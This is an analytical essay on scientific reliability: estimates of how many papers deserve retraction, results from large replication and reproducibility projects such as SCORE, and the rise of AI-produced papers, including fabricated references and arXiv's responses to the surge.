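One is a set of surveys. A 2009 analysis combined 18 surveys of scientists and found that about 2% admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. Mother Jones (2023) reports that surveys like these led the Retraction Watch team to its estimate of one in 50. But the 2% is a share of scientists, and the estimate is about papers. Suppose 100 scientists write 50 papers each, without co-authors, and two of them fabricate data in one paper each. Then 2% of the scientists have fabricated data, but only 0.04% of the papers contain it. The true share of papers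 could be higher than such a calculation suggests, because some people won't admit fraud even in an anonymous survey and some offenders are prolific. Joachim Boldt, the most-retracted author in Oppenlaender's data, has 129 retractions.

The other source is direct inspection of papers. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, screened the images in 20,621 papers from 40 journals by eye. They found problematic figures in 3.8% of the papers, and at least half of those, or at least 1.9% of the total, had features suggesting deliberate manipulation. Oransky quotes this result in the slide set *Retractions* under the heading "Two Percent?"

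This is much better evidence, since it counts papers and doesn't depend on confessions, but it still doesn't show that 2% of papers need retracting. A follow-up found that about 10.6% of papers with image problems in one journal, *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, warranted retraction. Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018) reports that, if the same share of papers with image problems warranted retraction across the 8.8 million biomedical papers indexed from 2009 to 2016, there would be about 35,000 candidates. This is 0.4% of papers, a fifth of the usual estimate.

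The 0.4% is also uncertain. The sample from the journal was small, so the plausible range is about 6,600 to 87,000 papers, or under 0.1% to 1%. The 10.6% also depends on what one journal was willing to retract, so the estimate is too low if that journal was lenient. Most importantly, the estimate covers only duplicated images, so it would miss a paper with invented patient records or a fatal coding error.

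Oransky has also used 2% for a third quantity, the share of papers produced simply to game the measures that decide careers. He told a committee of Canada's parliament in 2024 that the share is at least 2% by conservative estimates, according to openparliament.ca. These papers only partly overlap with those that have manipulated images.

Other estimates are far higher. The haemorrhage study found image problems in 40% of the articles it examined, and it cites a synthesis that put the combined rate of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism at one paper in seven. Much of this evidence comes from particular journals and small fields, and researchers may have chosen some of them because they already had doubts, so it would be risky to apply these rates to science as a whole.

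The 2% figure is therefore a reasonable guess, without a firm measurement to support it. The conclusion that journals retract too few papers is more certain than the figure itself. Even if only 0.4% of papers deserved retraction, the 2021 rate would cover less than a third of them, assuming every retracted paper deserved it. A better estimate would require experts to audit a random sample of papers from many fields, with access to the papers' data.

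### Why retractions are rising

More retractions could mean that more papers are bad, that people find more of the bad ones, or that journals act on more of what people find. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Making Sense of Retractions and Tackling Research Misconduct* (2024) noted that the 10,000 retractions of 2023 roughly equalled the total for the previous three years, and concluded that misconduct appeared to be "getting worse at an alarming rate". That inference is weak, because most of the 2023 retractions came from one publisher's clean-up of papers that were already in print, so any misconduct in them had happened earlier.

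Oransky prefers the second explanation. In *Rising Retraction Rates* (Bradford), he compares the rise to cancer screening, which makes cancer look more common because doctors find cases they used to miss. Retraction Watch told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that the growing rate was "a sign of progress". Oransky told WPR that better screening explains much, if not all, of the recent rise, but in the same answer he blamed paper mills for a dramatic increase. Both statements can be true only if mills were already producing fakes at a similar rate before anyone looked.

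Daniele Fanelli, who studies misconduct, made an older argument that retractions were rising because of better detection. If researchers were cutting more corners, he reasoned, small errors should increase along with serious ones, so journals should publish more corrections. But corrections had stayed flat since 1980. More journals were retracting papers, and the number of retractions at each had not grown, according to Retraction Watch's *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (2013). This supports the view that journals had become more willing to retract. The argument works less well for the years since, because a mill that sells fake papers can increase retractions without any honest researcher becoming more careless.

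The best evidence that bad papers actually became more common comes from Bik and colleagues, who screened papers published from 1995 to 2014 and found that problematic images became markedly more common in the last decade of that period. The same people screened old and new papers in a single project, so greater public attention to misconduct can't explain the increase. The study covers only one kind of fault, and part of the increase may reflect changes in how researchers prepare figures, but retraction counts provide no comparable evidence.

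Venturini and colleagues believe that editorial policy alone doesn't explain their data, because the share of authors with a retraction doubled about as fast as the share of papers retracted. This is weak evidence, since if sleuths find twice as many bad papers, roughly twice as many authors will have a retraction even if nobody's conduct has changed. The trends also differ by country. The risk of retraction for papers from China doubled every 3.5 years, while it recently levelled off or fell in the United States and fell over the whole period in Germany. Better detection alone would probably have raised the rate everywhere, unless it reached some countries and publishers much more than others. That is quite possible when a few publishers make most of the retractions. Venturini and colleagues say that they can't definitively separate the effects of misconduct and detection.

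The long rise in retractions probably has both causes. Detection and a greater willingness to retract can account for much of it, but the image survey and the growth of paper mills suggest that the number of bad papers has grown too. The retraction rate therefore can't be used on its own to monitor the quality of research, since it could fall because papers had improved or because sleuths had stopped looking for problems.

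Reasons for retraction don't help much to decide between these explanations. Misconduct and other ethical violations account for about 60% of retractions, according to Bradford, and Oransky puts honest error at about 20%. Among the individually retracted papers in Zheng and colleagues' study, 21% involved mistakes, but 29% had no stated reason or an unclassifiable one. Fabrication may also dominate because editors find it easier to justify a retraction for fraud than for a bad analysis. Honest error's 20% share of retractions is therefore not evidence that four-fifths of the errors in the literature are deliberate.

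### Whether retraction stops people using a paper

A retraction protects readers only if they hear about it. Researchers still cite retracted papers. Zhou and colleagues note that many systematic reviews, which pool results from multiple studies to guide medical decisions, have cited them. Oppenlaender points to earlier work that found retracted research in policy documents.

Zheng and colleagues found that retracted papers with heavy news coverage were cited more often per year after their retraction than before it. They suggest that the coverage led to more citations by making the papers more visible. Some of those citations may come from authors discussing the retraction, and others from papers already on their way to publication, so a citation count can't show whether the citing author still believed the finding.

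Earlier research reviewed by Zheng and colleagues found that the later a journal retracts a paper, the more citations the paper tends to receive afterwards. This may be because a claim is harder to correct once other studies have built on it. Papers retracted for plagiarism also receive more later citations than those retracted for fabrication, which is less worrying because a plagiarised result may still be true.

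Some publishers make it harder to learn that a paper had problems. About 2.4% of the retractions in Oppenlaender's sample are behind a paywall, compared with 5.8% at IEEE. ACM can remove a work from its website and keep it in a private archive, so outsiders can't check which works it removed or why, and someone who cited one may never learn that it was removed.

Elizabeth Suelzer, who works at a medical library in Milwaukee, told WPR that the reference managers EndNote and Zotero now check users' saved papers against Retraction Watch's data. An AI system that searches or summarises papers would need a similar check, because a copy saved before the retraction carries no warning. These checks catch only papers that a journal has already retracted.

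The immunologist Mark Hanson doubts that any of this is worth much effort. He told Bradford that researchers move on from bad studies, and that a prominent expression of concern would work as well as a retraction. He may be right about specialists, who often know which results in their field to distrust. Newcomers lack that knowledge, as Hanson accepts, and so do doctors and officials outside the field who use its research. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher who investigates suspect papers, points out that scientists waste time and money when they try to build on experiments that never took place.

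## What replication and reproduction projects show

Sleuths mostly look at papers that already seem suspicious, so their records can't show how often ordinary findings are unreliable. Replication projects can give a better estimate, because their organisers can choose the papers before anyone knows which findings will replicate.

The largest such project is Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA wanted software that could score how much to trust a published claim, and it needed many checked claims to test the scores against. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part between 2019 and 2026. They sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals.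 The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, in separate papers on replication, reproduction and robustness.

### Half the replications succeeded

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. Before starting, each team wrote a plan, put it through peer review and registered it publicly. The reviewers included an original author if one agreed. Teams collected new data for 98 of the papers. For the other 66, they found existing data that the original authors had not used.

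By the most common standard, a replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. An effect is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. By this standard, 49.3% of the papers replicated. For another 40.4%, the replication found no significant effect, and for 9.7% it found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Some papers contributed several claims, and 55.1% of all claims replicated.

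The effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so a typical effect accounted for about 6% of the variation in the original studies and about 1% in the replications.

Some shrinkage would happen even if every original study had been honest and careful. A study that overestimates an effect by luck is more likely to reach significance than one that underestimates it, so any collection of significant results contains too many overestimates. SCORE tested only positive results, but that can't have added much selection, because when Tyner and colleagues extracted every result from a subsample of 200 papers, 89.6% were significant. Most of the selection happened earlier, when authors and journals chose which results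 to publish.

The 49.3% figure describes the papers SCORE tested and may not hold for social science as a whole. SCORE chose 1,500 papers at random as eligible for replication, but teams started work on only 198 and finished 164. Which papers they attempted depended on money, time and available expertise. Studies that are cheap to repeat could be more or less reliable than expensive ones. Rates by field ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but only 13 education papers were tested, and the differences between fields were not statistically significant.

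### How the criterion changes the verdict

Tyner and colleagues judged the same replications by 13 criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. A hypothetical example with SCORE's median values shows how this can happen. Suppose the original study had 206 participants and found a correlation of 0.25, and the replication had 545 participants and found 0.10. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, is 0.12 to 0.37 for the original and 0.02 to 0.18 for the replication.

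| Criterion | Invented study | SCORE papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original and replication data, combined, show a significant effect | Success | 74.8% |
| Replication result is within the range the original predicts, allowing for chance in both studies | Success, narrowly | 51.2% |
| Replication alone shows a significant effect in the same direction | Success | 49.3% |
| Replication result is inside the original's confidence interval | Failure | 38.6% |
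| Original result is inside the replication's confidence interval | Failure | 28.6% |

The replication suggests that the effect is real but much smaller than reported. A psychologist who wants to know whether the effect exists would call that a success, but an official deciding whether a programme is worth its cost would probably call it a failure, because that decision depends on the size of the effect.

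The criteria at both ends of the table have known biases. Combining the data is lenient because every original result was positive, so half of the evidence favours success from the start. The confidence-interval criteria are strict because they also fail a replication that finds a larger effect than the original. The significance standard is a sensible middle choice, but anyone who quotes "half of studies fail to replicate" should say which standard they are using.

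### Why a failure doesn't prove the original wrong

Replications can miss real effects. The median SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original estimate, but original estimates tend to be too large, and smaller effects are harder to detect. In the invented study, if the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 participants would fail to find a significant effect about 35% of the time.

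A replication may also differ from the original study in some way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. Someone repeating it now could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of Obama produced the original result, and perhaps nobody knows that. Replicators can also make mistakes, although SCORE's advance review of plans makes this less likely.

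A successful replication doesn't prove that the original finding is correct. If both studies used the same misleading questionnaire, they can agree and both be wrong. This is one reason a replication result is weaker grounds for correcting a paper than a duplicated image or a faulty line of code.

### Getting the same numbers from the same data

Reproduction should be much easier than replication because it needs no new data, but SCORE could not get the data for most of the papers it tried to reproduce. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind a random sample of 600 papers. They searched the papers and online archives, then emailed the authors. They obtained the authors' data for 144 papers (24%). For another 38, they found sources, such as public records, from which they could rebuild the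 dataset.

Analysts tested 143 papers. They reproduced the published numbers exactly for 53.6% of them, and at least approximately for 73.5%. A result counted as approximately reproduced if the effect was within 15% of the original, or if the p-value, which researchers use to judge statistical significance, was within 0.05 of the original.

Whether analysts could reproduce a paper's results depended heavily on what its authors had shared. With both data and code, analysts reproduced 91% of papers at least approximately and 77% exactly, according to the Center for Open Science. When they had to rebuild the dataset from its sources, those figures fell to 38% and 11%. Some of these failures may come from the rebuilding, since papers rarely describe every step of preparing the data.

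Analysts at least approximately reproduced the equivalent of 105 papers, which is 73.5% of those tested but 17.5% of the original 600. Miske and colleagues point out that the two percentages measure different things. The higher one is a better guide to how accurately authors report their results. The lower one is more useful for oversight because it shows how much of the literature an outsider can confirm with reasonable effort.

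### Different analysts, same data

The robustness part of SCORE is also known as Multi100. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) chose one claim from each of 100 studies and gave each claim, with the original data, to at least five analysts. Each analyst worked independently and decided how best to test the claim.

In 74% of the 504 reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original paper. In 24% the analyst found no effect or an inconclusive one, and in 2% the analyst found an effect in the opposite direction. Effect sizes matched much less often. Only 34% of the estimates came within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, a standardized measure on which 0.2 is conventionally a small effect, and 57% came within 0.2.

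Agreement was also less common for whole studies than for single analyses. All the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half did in 80. Agreement was more common for experiments than for observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment. Observational data usually leave more choices open, such as which other influences to adjust for.

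The analysts' self-rated statistical expertise made no visible difference, so incompetence is probably not the main explanation. The sample may make the literature look better than it is, because Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they could not get or whose original numbers they could not reproduce. The analysts had also seen the original paper, which may have steered some of them towards its methods.

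### Economics and political science with the data in hand

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) reports a second large project, published in *Nature* alongside SCORE. The project checked 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Most of those journals employ a data editor to enforce the rule. Many of the checks began at "replication games", one-day events where each small team of researchers checks a paper in its own subfield.

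The teams reproduced more than 85% of the claims. They fixed trivial obstacles, such as missing software packages, rather than counting them as failures. They then tried other reasonable analyses, and 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. That share was lowest, at 45%, when a team changed how the outcome was measured. Only three papers lost all their significant results.

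The teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting minor inconveniences. In some, large numbers of observations appeared twice. In others, the code mislabelled who had received the treatment, or used a different statistical model from the one the article described. Not every error changed a conclusion. Rerunning the code can miss such errors. Data editors don't look for them, since they check only that the code runs and that its output resembles the results in the article.

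Brodeur and colleagues think that a quarter is an underestimate. Many authors had not shared their raw data or the code that cleaned it, so the teams could not check how the data had been cleaned. Teams with more coding experience found fewer robust results, so the 72% might have been lower if experts had checked every paper. In the model introduced earlier, *d*, the share of faults that a checker finds, depends on who checks.

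The median effect in these reanalyses was 99% of the published one, while the typical effect in SCORE's replications was less than half the original size. The main reason is probably that a reanalysis uses the same data. If a study overestimated an effect because its sample was unusual, only new data can reveal that. A few of Brodeur's teams did add new data, such as a later wave of the same survey, and 87% of those estimates held up. However, that is a less demanding test than most of SCORE's, and Brodeur's papers were also more recent and mostly not experiments.

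### Whether data-sharing rules explain the difference

Brodeur's reproduction rate was 85%. SCORE's was 73.5% among testable papers and 17.5% among all papers. Access to data and code can account for nearly all of the difference between the two projects. When SCORE's analysts had both, they at least approximately reproduced 91% of papers, which is no worse than Brodeur's rate.

There is fairly good evidence that journals' rules make authors share their data and code. Miske and colleagues found data for 16% of papers in journals with no sharing rules, 66% in journals that required both data and code, and all of the papers in the few journals that also checked the results. These comparisons could partly reflect differences between fields, since 78% of the economics and political science journals had a sharing rule in 2018, compared with 7% of the others. Brodeur and colleagues have better evidence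 because they followed the same journals over time. The share of articles with a data and code package rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021. At journals that appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came in the first year.

Results are harder to reproduce when data are shared without code or clear instructions. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* reports a test of 25 psychology articles that had earned a badge for open data. Analysts could reproduce the target numbers in nine of them without help and in six more after asking the authors. Most of the problems came from unclear descriptions of the analysis.

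There is no sign that the rules make findings more robust. The conclusions held in 74% of SCORE's reanalyses, and 72% of the significant estimates held in Brodeur's, although the two projects measured robustness differently. Brodeur and colleagues also found no link between robustness and whether authors had provided raw data. That makes sense, since publishing a fragile analysis in full lets others discover that it is fragile but doesn't make it more robust.

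The share of the 62 journals in SCORE's sample that required data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% by mid-2025. SCORE's figures therefore probably understate access to data for recent papers.

### When the materials are missing

Missing data is one obstacle to replicating laboratory research. A replicator may also need a particular cell line, a strain of mouse or an exact procedure that the paper left out. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology aimed to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. After eight years, it had completed 50 experiments from 23 of the papers.

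The organisers of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology reported in 2021 that none of the 193 experiments they planned to repeat was described fully enough in the original paper for them to design a repeat without contacting the authors. For about a third of the experiments, the authors gave no help or did not answer. Fewer than half of the results the project managed to test held up, according to The New York Times (2026).

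The 143 experiments the project never completed count as neither successes nor failures. Incomplete reporting therefore protects a paper from this kind of scrutiny, whether or not its authors intend that. Failure rates in replication projects describe only the research that outsiders were able to repeat, and they are not evidence that the rest is equally reliable.

### What the checks cost and how much they cover

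The cancer project cost about $2 million, or roughly $40,000 per completed experiment. Checks that reuse existing data are much cheaper but still take a lot of work. Brodeur's teams spent an average of 13 active days on each paper, with wide variation. Aczel and colleagues count 457 analysts for the 100 studies in Multi100. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), who have had AI models repeat some of this work, give the number as 507 in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. Both counts work out to about five analysts per study, each testing a single claim.

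As a result, these projects cover a tiny share of published research. SCORE replicated 164 papers, reproduced or tried to reproduce 143, and tested the robustness of 100, which makes at most 407 papers in seven years. The New York Times puts the world's output at more than 10 million studies and other publications a year. At that rate, researchers published some 70 million over the same period, and SCORE checked at most about one in 170,000. By comparison, PubPeer's commenters had covered about one paper in 3,000.

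The total includes reviews, theoretical work and other publications that nobody could replicate, so the share replicated is higher among testable papers. But it would still be far below 1% even if the total were much smaller. SCORE replicated only 4% of the 3,900 papers in its pool.

The replication games are the best evidence that human checking can grow. By late 2025 the Institute for Replication, which runs them, had held 80 events with more than 3,500 participants, mostly volunteers who wanted to support open science and improve their skills. It now holds an event every two weeks. If about 44 people attend each event and every team of four takes a different paper, participants could check about 290 papers a year, or only about one in 35,000 new publications.

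Paying for the work wouldn't easily close the gap. At 13 days per paper, checking a tenth of each year's publications would occupy about 59,000 teams full time. The teams would also need people who could be doing their own research, which universities usually reward.

### What happens after a failed replication

Researchers often struggle to publish failed replications. The New York Times reports that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell could not replicate an AI study's results, and a journal rejected her paper for lack of novelty. Most of the Alzheimer's researchers who failed to find Lesné's protein never published that result either.

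Few readers of an original study seem to notice when a failed replication is published. Paul von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, tracked citations to 98 psychology papers from 2008 that a large replication project had tested. Papers that failed to replicate lost only 5% to 9% of their citations relative to papers that replicated, and that difference could have been due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the later articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. Some researchers may cite a failed study to criticise it, but they would normally mention the replication.

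Journals have little reason to issue a notice either, because a single failed replication rarely shows that a finding is unreliable enough to retract. The original authors can often point to a difference in method, and the argument may go on for years. The New York Times describes one such case at Monte Verde in Chile, where archaeologists dated a hunting camp to about 14,500 years ago. Almost 50 years passed before an independent team repeated the work and concluded that people had lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute this.

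A failed replication seldom changes the public record of the paper it tested. This is partly justified, because retracting papers after a single failure would remove some true findings. But editors could link every replication to the original paper, whatever the replication found, without passing judgement on anyone. Readers would then at least know when the evidence is mixed.

A coding error is easier to act on, since the authors can check it themselves. The Institute for Replication sends each report to the original authors, then publishes it with any reply. About 95% of the authors it contacted responded, and after discussion the two sides still disagreed over only 23% of the articles. That is a much better outcome than most PubPeer comments get, but the report appears on the institute's site rather than as an editorial notice, so someone who reads only the journal may never see it.

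### Predicting which claims will replicate

If people or software could predict which claims would fail to replicate, researchers could reserve replications for the doubtful ones. SCORE tested such predictions on a large scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of collecting human forecasts for 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets whose value depended on the outcome of a replication, so an asset's price served as a forecast. In the repliCATS project, groups discussed each claim under a structured procedure.

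By each method's best-performing measure, repliCATS forecasts of actual replications were right 76% of the time and Replication Markets forecasts 78%. Both are well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, though choosing the best measure for each makes the results look a little better. Smaller studies are less encouraging. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found only suggestive evidence that market prices tracked the results for 28 classic psychology findings.

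Forecasts this accurate can help in choosing which claims to check. Suppose half of all claims would fail to replicate, and forecasters are right 77% of the time about both good and bad claims. A team would find 50 failures by repeating 100 claims chosen at random, but 77 by repeating 100 claims the forecasters distrust. The other 23 distrusted claims would replicate, so a bad forecast is not enough to reject a paper.

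SCORE commissioned three automated systems, which did worse. In one, software bots traded with each other in a simulated market. None of the three was consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science. Its director, Brian Nosek, told The New York Times that the software was picking up some signal but would need to be far more accurate to be used alone.

In a public competition, the Center for Open Science asked teams to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate. It scored them by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. In the first round, on 132 claims, none of the ten teams beat 0.25. In the second round, on 130 claims, each of the 15 teams beat it with their best model. Doing better than a constant answer of 50% is a modest achievement, but the improvement suggests that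 software can learn something about which claims will replicate.

There may be no general sign of a trustworthy paper for such a system to detect. Across SCORE, measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. A paper whose numbers reproduce exactly can still fail to replicate, and software trained to recognise tidy, well-documented work won't necessarily recognise true claims. But the three SCORE systems came out of a programme that began in 2019, so their results are a poor guide to what current language models could do.

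## How much research AI produces and what goes wrong in it

PubPeer commenters and replication teams checked only a tiny share of papers even when people did nearly all the research. AI has since made papers much quicker to produce. Nobody keeps a count of AI-produced research, so estimates of its volume have to rely on indirect signs, mainly the number of new papers and the amount of AI-written text in them.

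### The rise in submissions

The best-documented surge is at arXiv, the largest preprint server, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

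At the earlier growth rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026. It received nearly 16,000 more. This difference is a crude measure of the surge, and it doesn't show how many papers AI produced. AI may have done much of the work in some papers that would have existed anyway, and some of the extra papers may be human studies that an author wrote up faster with a chatbot. Boboris says that submissions per author are rising sharply at open repositories in general, which suggests that faster production explains more of the surge than new researchers do.

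Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years, according to Avasthi (2026). Some of that growth must come from the subject's popularity, since people write many papers about AI themselves.

### How arXiv has tried to limit the flow

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Many of the reviews it had been receiving were little more than an "annotated bibliography", according to The Decoder. In January 2026 it began to require that an established author endorse each new one, where an academic email address had previously been enough, as Gault (2026) recounts.

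In May arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include citations to papers that do not exist and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as a reminder to put in the true experimental figures. An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses. Before posting freely again, a banned author may have to publish in reputable peer-reviewed venues, typically three times.

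Research-integrity experts welcomed arXiv's bans but doubted that it could enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The rule also catches carelessness more than bad research, because an author who deletes the stray remarks and checks the references can submit the same worthless analysis without risking a ban.

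The fourth change, on 1 October 2026, capped each person at two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at a time. Rejected papers count towards the cap. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and using up the moderators' time, which delayed other people's papers by days or weeks. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

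arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October has an extra day, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. Growth of 40% a year would normally add nearly 3% in a month. The cap may therefore have slowed growth a little, though a single month is poor evidence because submissions also vary with conference deadlines. A large drop was never likely, because most researchers don't write two papers a month, and those who do can take turns submitting with their co-authors, since the cap counts only the person who submits.

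### How much of the text AI writes

A more direct approach is to run published papers through a detector of AI-written text. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* did this for 13 well-known biomedical journals, using the commercial detector Pangram. Pangram flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of the papers from 2025 and in almost none from 2021 to 2024. Only six of 5,077 papers appeared to be AI-written throughout. None of the six disclosed using AI, although the journals required disclosure.

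A survey like this depends on the detector's false-positive rate, the share of human-written papers that it wrongly flags. She cites benchmarks that put Pangram's rate between 0.01% and 0.1%. She also ran Pangram on 1,000 papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged none. A true rate of up to about 0.3% could produce that result by chance, but even 0.3% would explain very little of the 12.4%.

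False alarms matter more for the six papers, since a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about five in 5,077. She therefore checked 18 other 2025 papers by the same senior authors, and Pangram classified only two of them as fully human-written. Random errors would not cluster in the same laboratories, so most of the six detections are probably correct.

Pangram also misses some AI text. When She had models rewrite sections of human papers, Pangram detected every section rewritten by three of the models, but only seven of ten abstracts rewritten by a ChatGPT version released shortly before the test. Human editing may hide more AI text, so 12.4% could well be too low.

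Other detectors are much less reliable on scientific papers. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three on 390 AI-generated papers, with each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of human papers. Binoculars caught 24% of the AI papers, DetectGPT 15% and NTS 12%. A survey using Binoculars at this setting would flag 5% of papers if AI had written none of them and about 7% if AI had written a tenth, so the results would barely differ.

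Even a perfect detector of AI text could not measure how much research AI conducts, because it would miss AI analyses that people wrote up and flag many human studies that were written with AI. The study by She found AI passages in 32% of papers from South Korean institutions and 26% from Chinese ones, but only 7.4% from American ones. This pattern is consistent with many authors using AI mainly to write in a second language, which need not affect the science. Most of the flagged papers contained only a few passages of AI text, and the study excluded methods sections.

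Authors often don't disclose that they used AI, so disclosures can't show how much research it produces. According to researchers cited by Retraction Watch, an astrophysics paper "performed by AI" went through three rounds of peer review before the process was halted over the lack of disclosure. We can infer little from this about whether the paper's results were sound.

### References to papers that do not exist

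Fabricated references are the best-measured fault associated with AI. A language model asked for sources can produce a correctly formatted reference to a paper that doesn't exist, with real researchers' names and a believable date. *Fabricated citations* (2026), an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and their colleagues, is the main evidence on how many of these references are published.

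The team extracted 125.6 million references from nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives to each paper it indexes. Software compared the title in each reference with the title PubMed holds under that number. A language model then removed mismatches that looked like sloppy formatting, such as an abbreviated title. The team searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four had the work.

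They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose quickly:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

That is a tenfold rise. The "12-fold" increase in many news reports is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which grew faster because some papers contain several. Most affected papers probably contain only one or two fabricated references among dozens of real ones.

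Three reviewers checked 500 of the results without knowing how the software had classified them, and the system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it called fabricated may be real. The team did not measure recall, and the method probably misses many cases. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's number. Invented references with no number were among the 23% that the team excluded, along with websites and books. The estimate of one in 277 papers is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. *Nature* has estimated that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might include invalid AI-generated references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

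The audit could not determine whether a person or an AI invented each reference, as Practical Neurology notes. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* describes paper mills that supplied entirely made-up references long before chatbots. But *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* suggests that human researchers rarely invent citations, and its authors knew of no reported cases. The timing also points to AI, since the sharpest rise began in mid-2024 as AI writing tools spread. If the causes present in 2023 had all stayed at their 2023 levels, they would account for only about a tenth of the affected papers in early 2026. Paper mills may well have grown since 2023, but they can use AI too.

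A fabricated reference shows that no author checked that source, and it is reasonable to wonder what else they didn't check, even though the study's results may still be right. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that in an editorial the journal's editors co-wrote, at least nine of 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors.

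Journals have done little about the papers in the audit, even though anyone can check in a few minutes whether a cited paper exists. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers remained uncorrected. Many were recent, so more notices may follow. By comparison, journals had acted on 21.5% of the papers that PubPeer commenters accused of serious faults, and those cases were usually much harder to judge.

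### Thin and formulaic papers

Many of the papers that trouble arXiv's moderators contain no fabrication. Gault reports that arXiv has seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of researchers splitting one study into several articles. Medical journals may have a similar problem. In October 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline that AI was flooding them with "meaningless" research.

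Open health datasets make this kind of paper easy to produce. A national health survey might record 20 illnesses and 50 features of people's diet and habits, which gives 1,000 possible pairings. If no feature had a real link to any illness, about 50 pairings would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. An AI system can test all 1,000 in an afternoon and write a paper about each of those 50. The papers' findings would be due to chance, even though their data were real and their arithmetic correct.

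A reproduction would confirm the numbers in each of these papers. The fault is that the papers don't mention the other 950 tests. A reader could detect this by noticing dozens of near-identical papers on the same dataset, or by testing the claims on new data. People wrote such papers before AI, but choosing the variables, running the analysis and writing the text took long enough to limit how many they could produce.

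### Papers whose parts do not fit together

Oh and colleagues looked for faults in the reasoning of AI-generated papers. They use "scientific slop" for papers in which each part looks plausible but the parts don't connect properly, and they measure it in six ways:

- how many sections, tables and figures no other section refers to
- how many sentences mostly repeat earlier sections
- how many key claims appear before anything that supports them
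- how many citations stand alone, without any comparison to other work
- how much clutter the diagrams of the method contain
- whether a paper that reports overall results gives any concrete example

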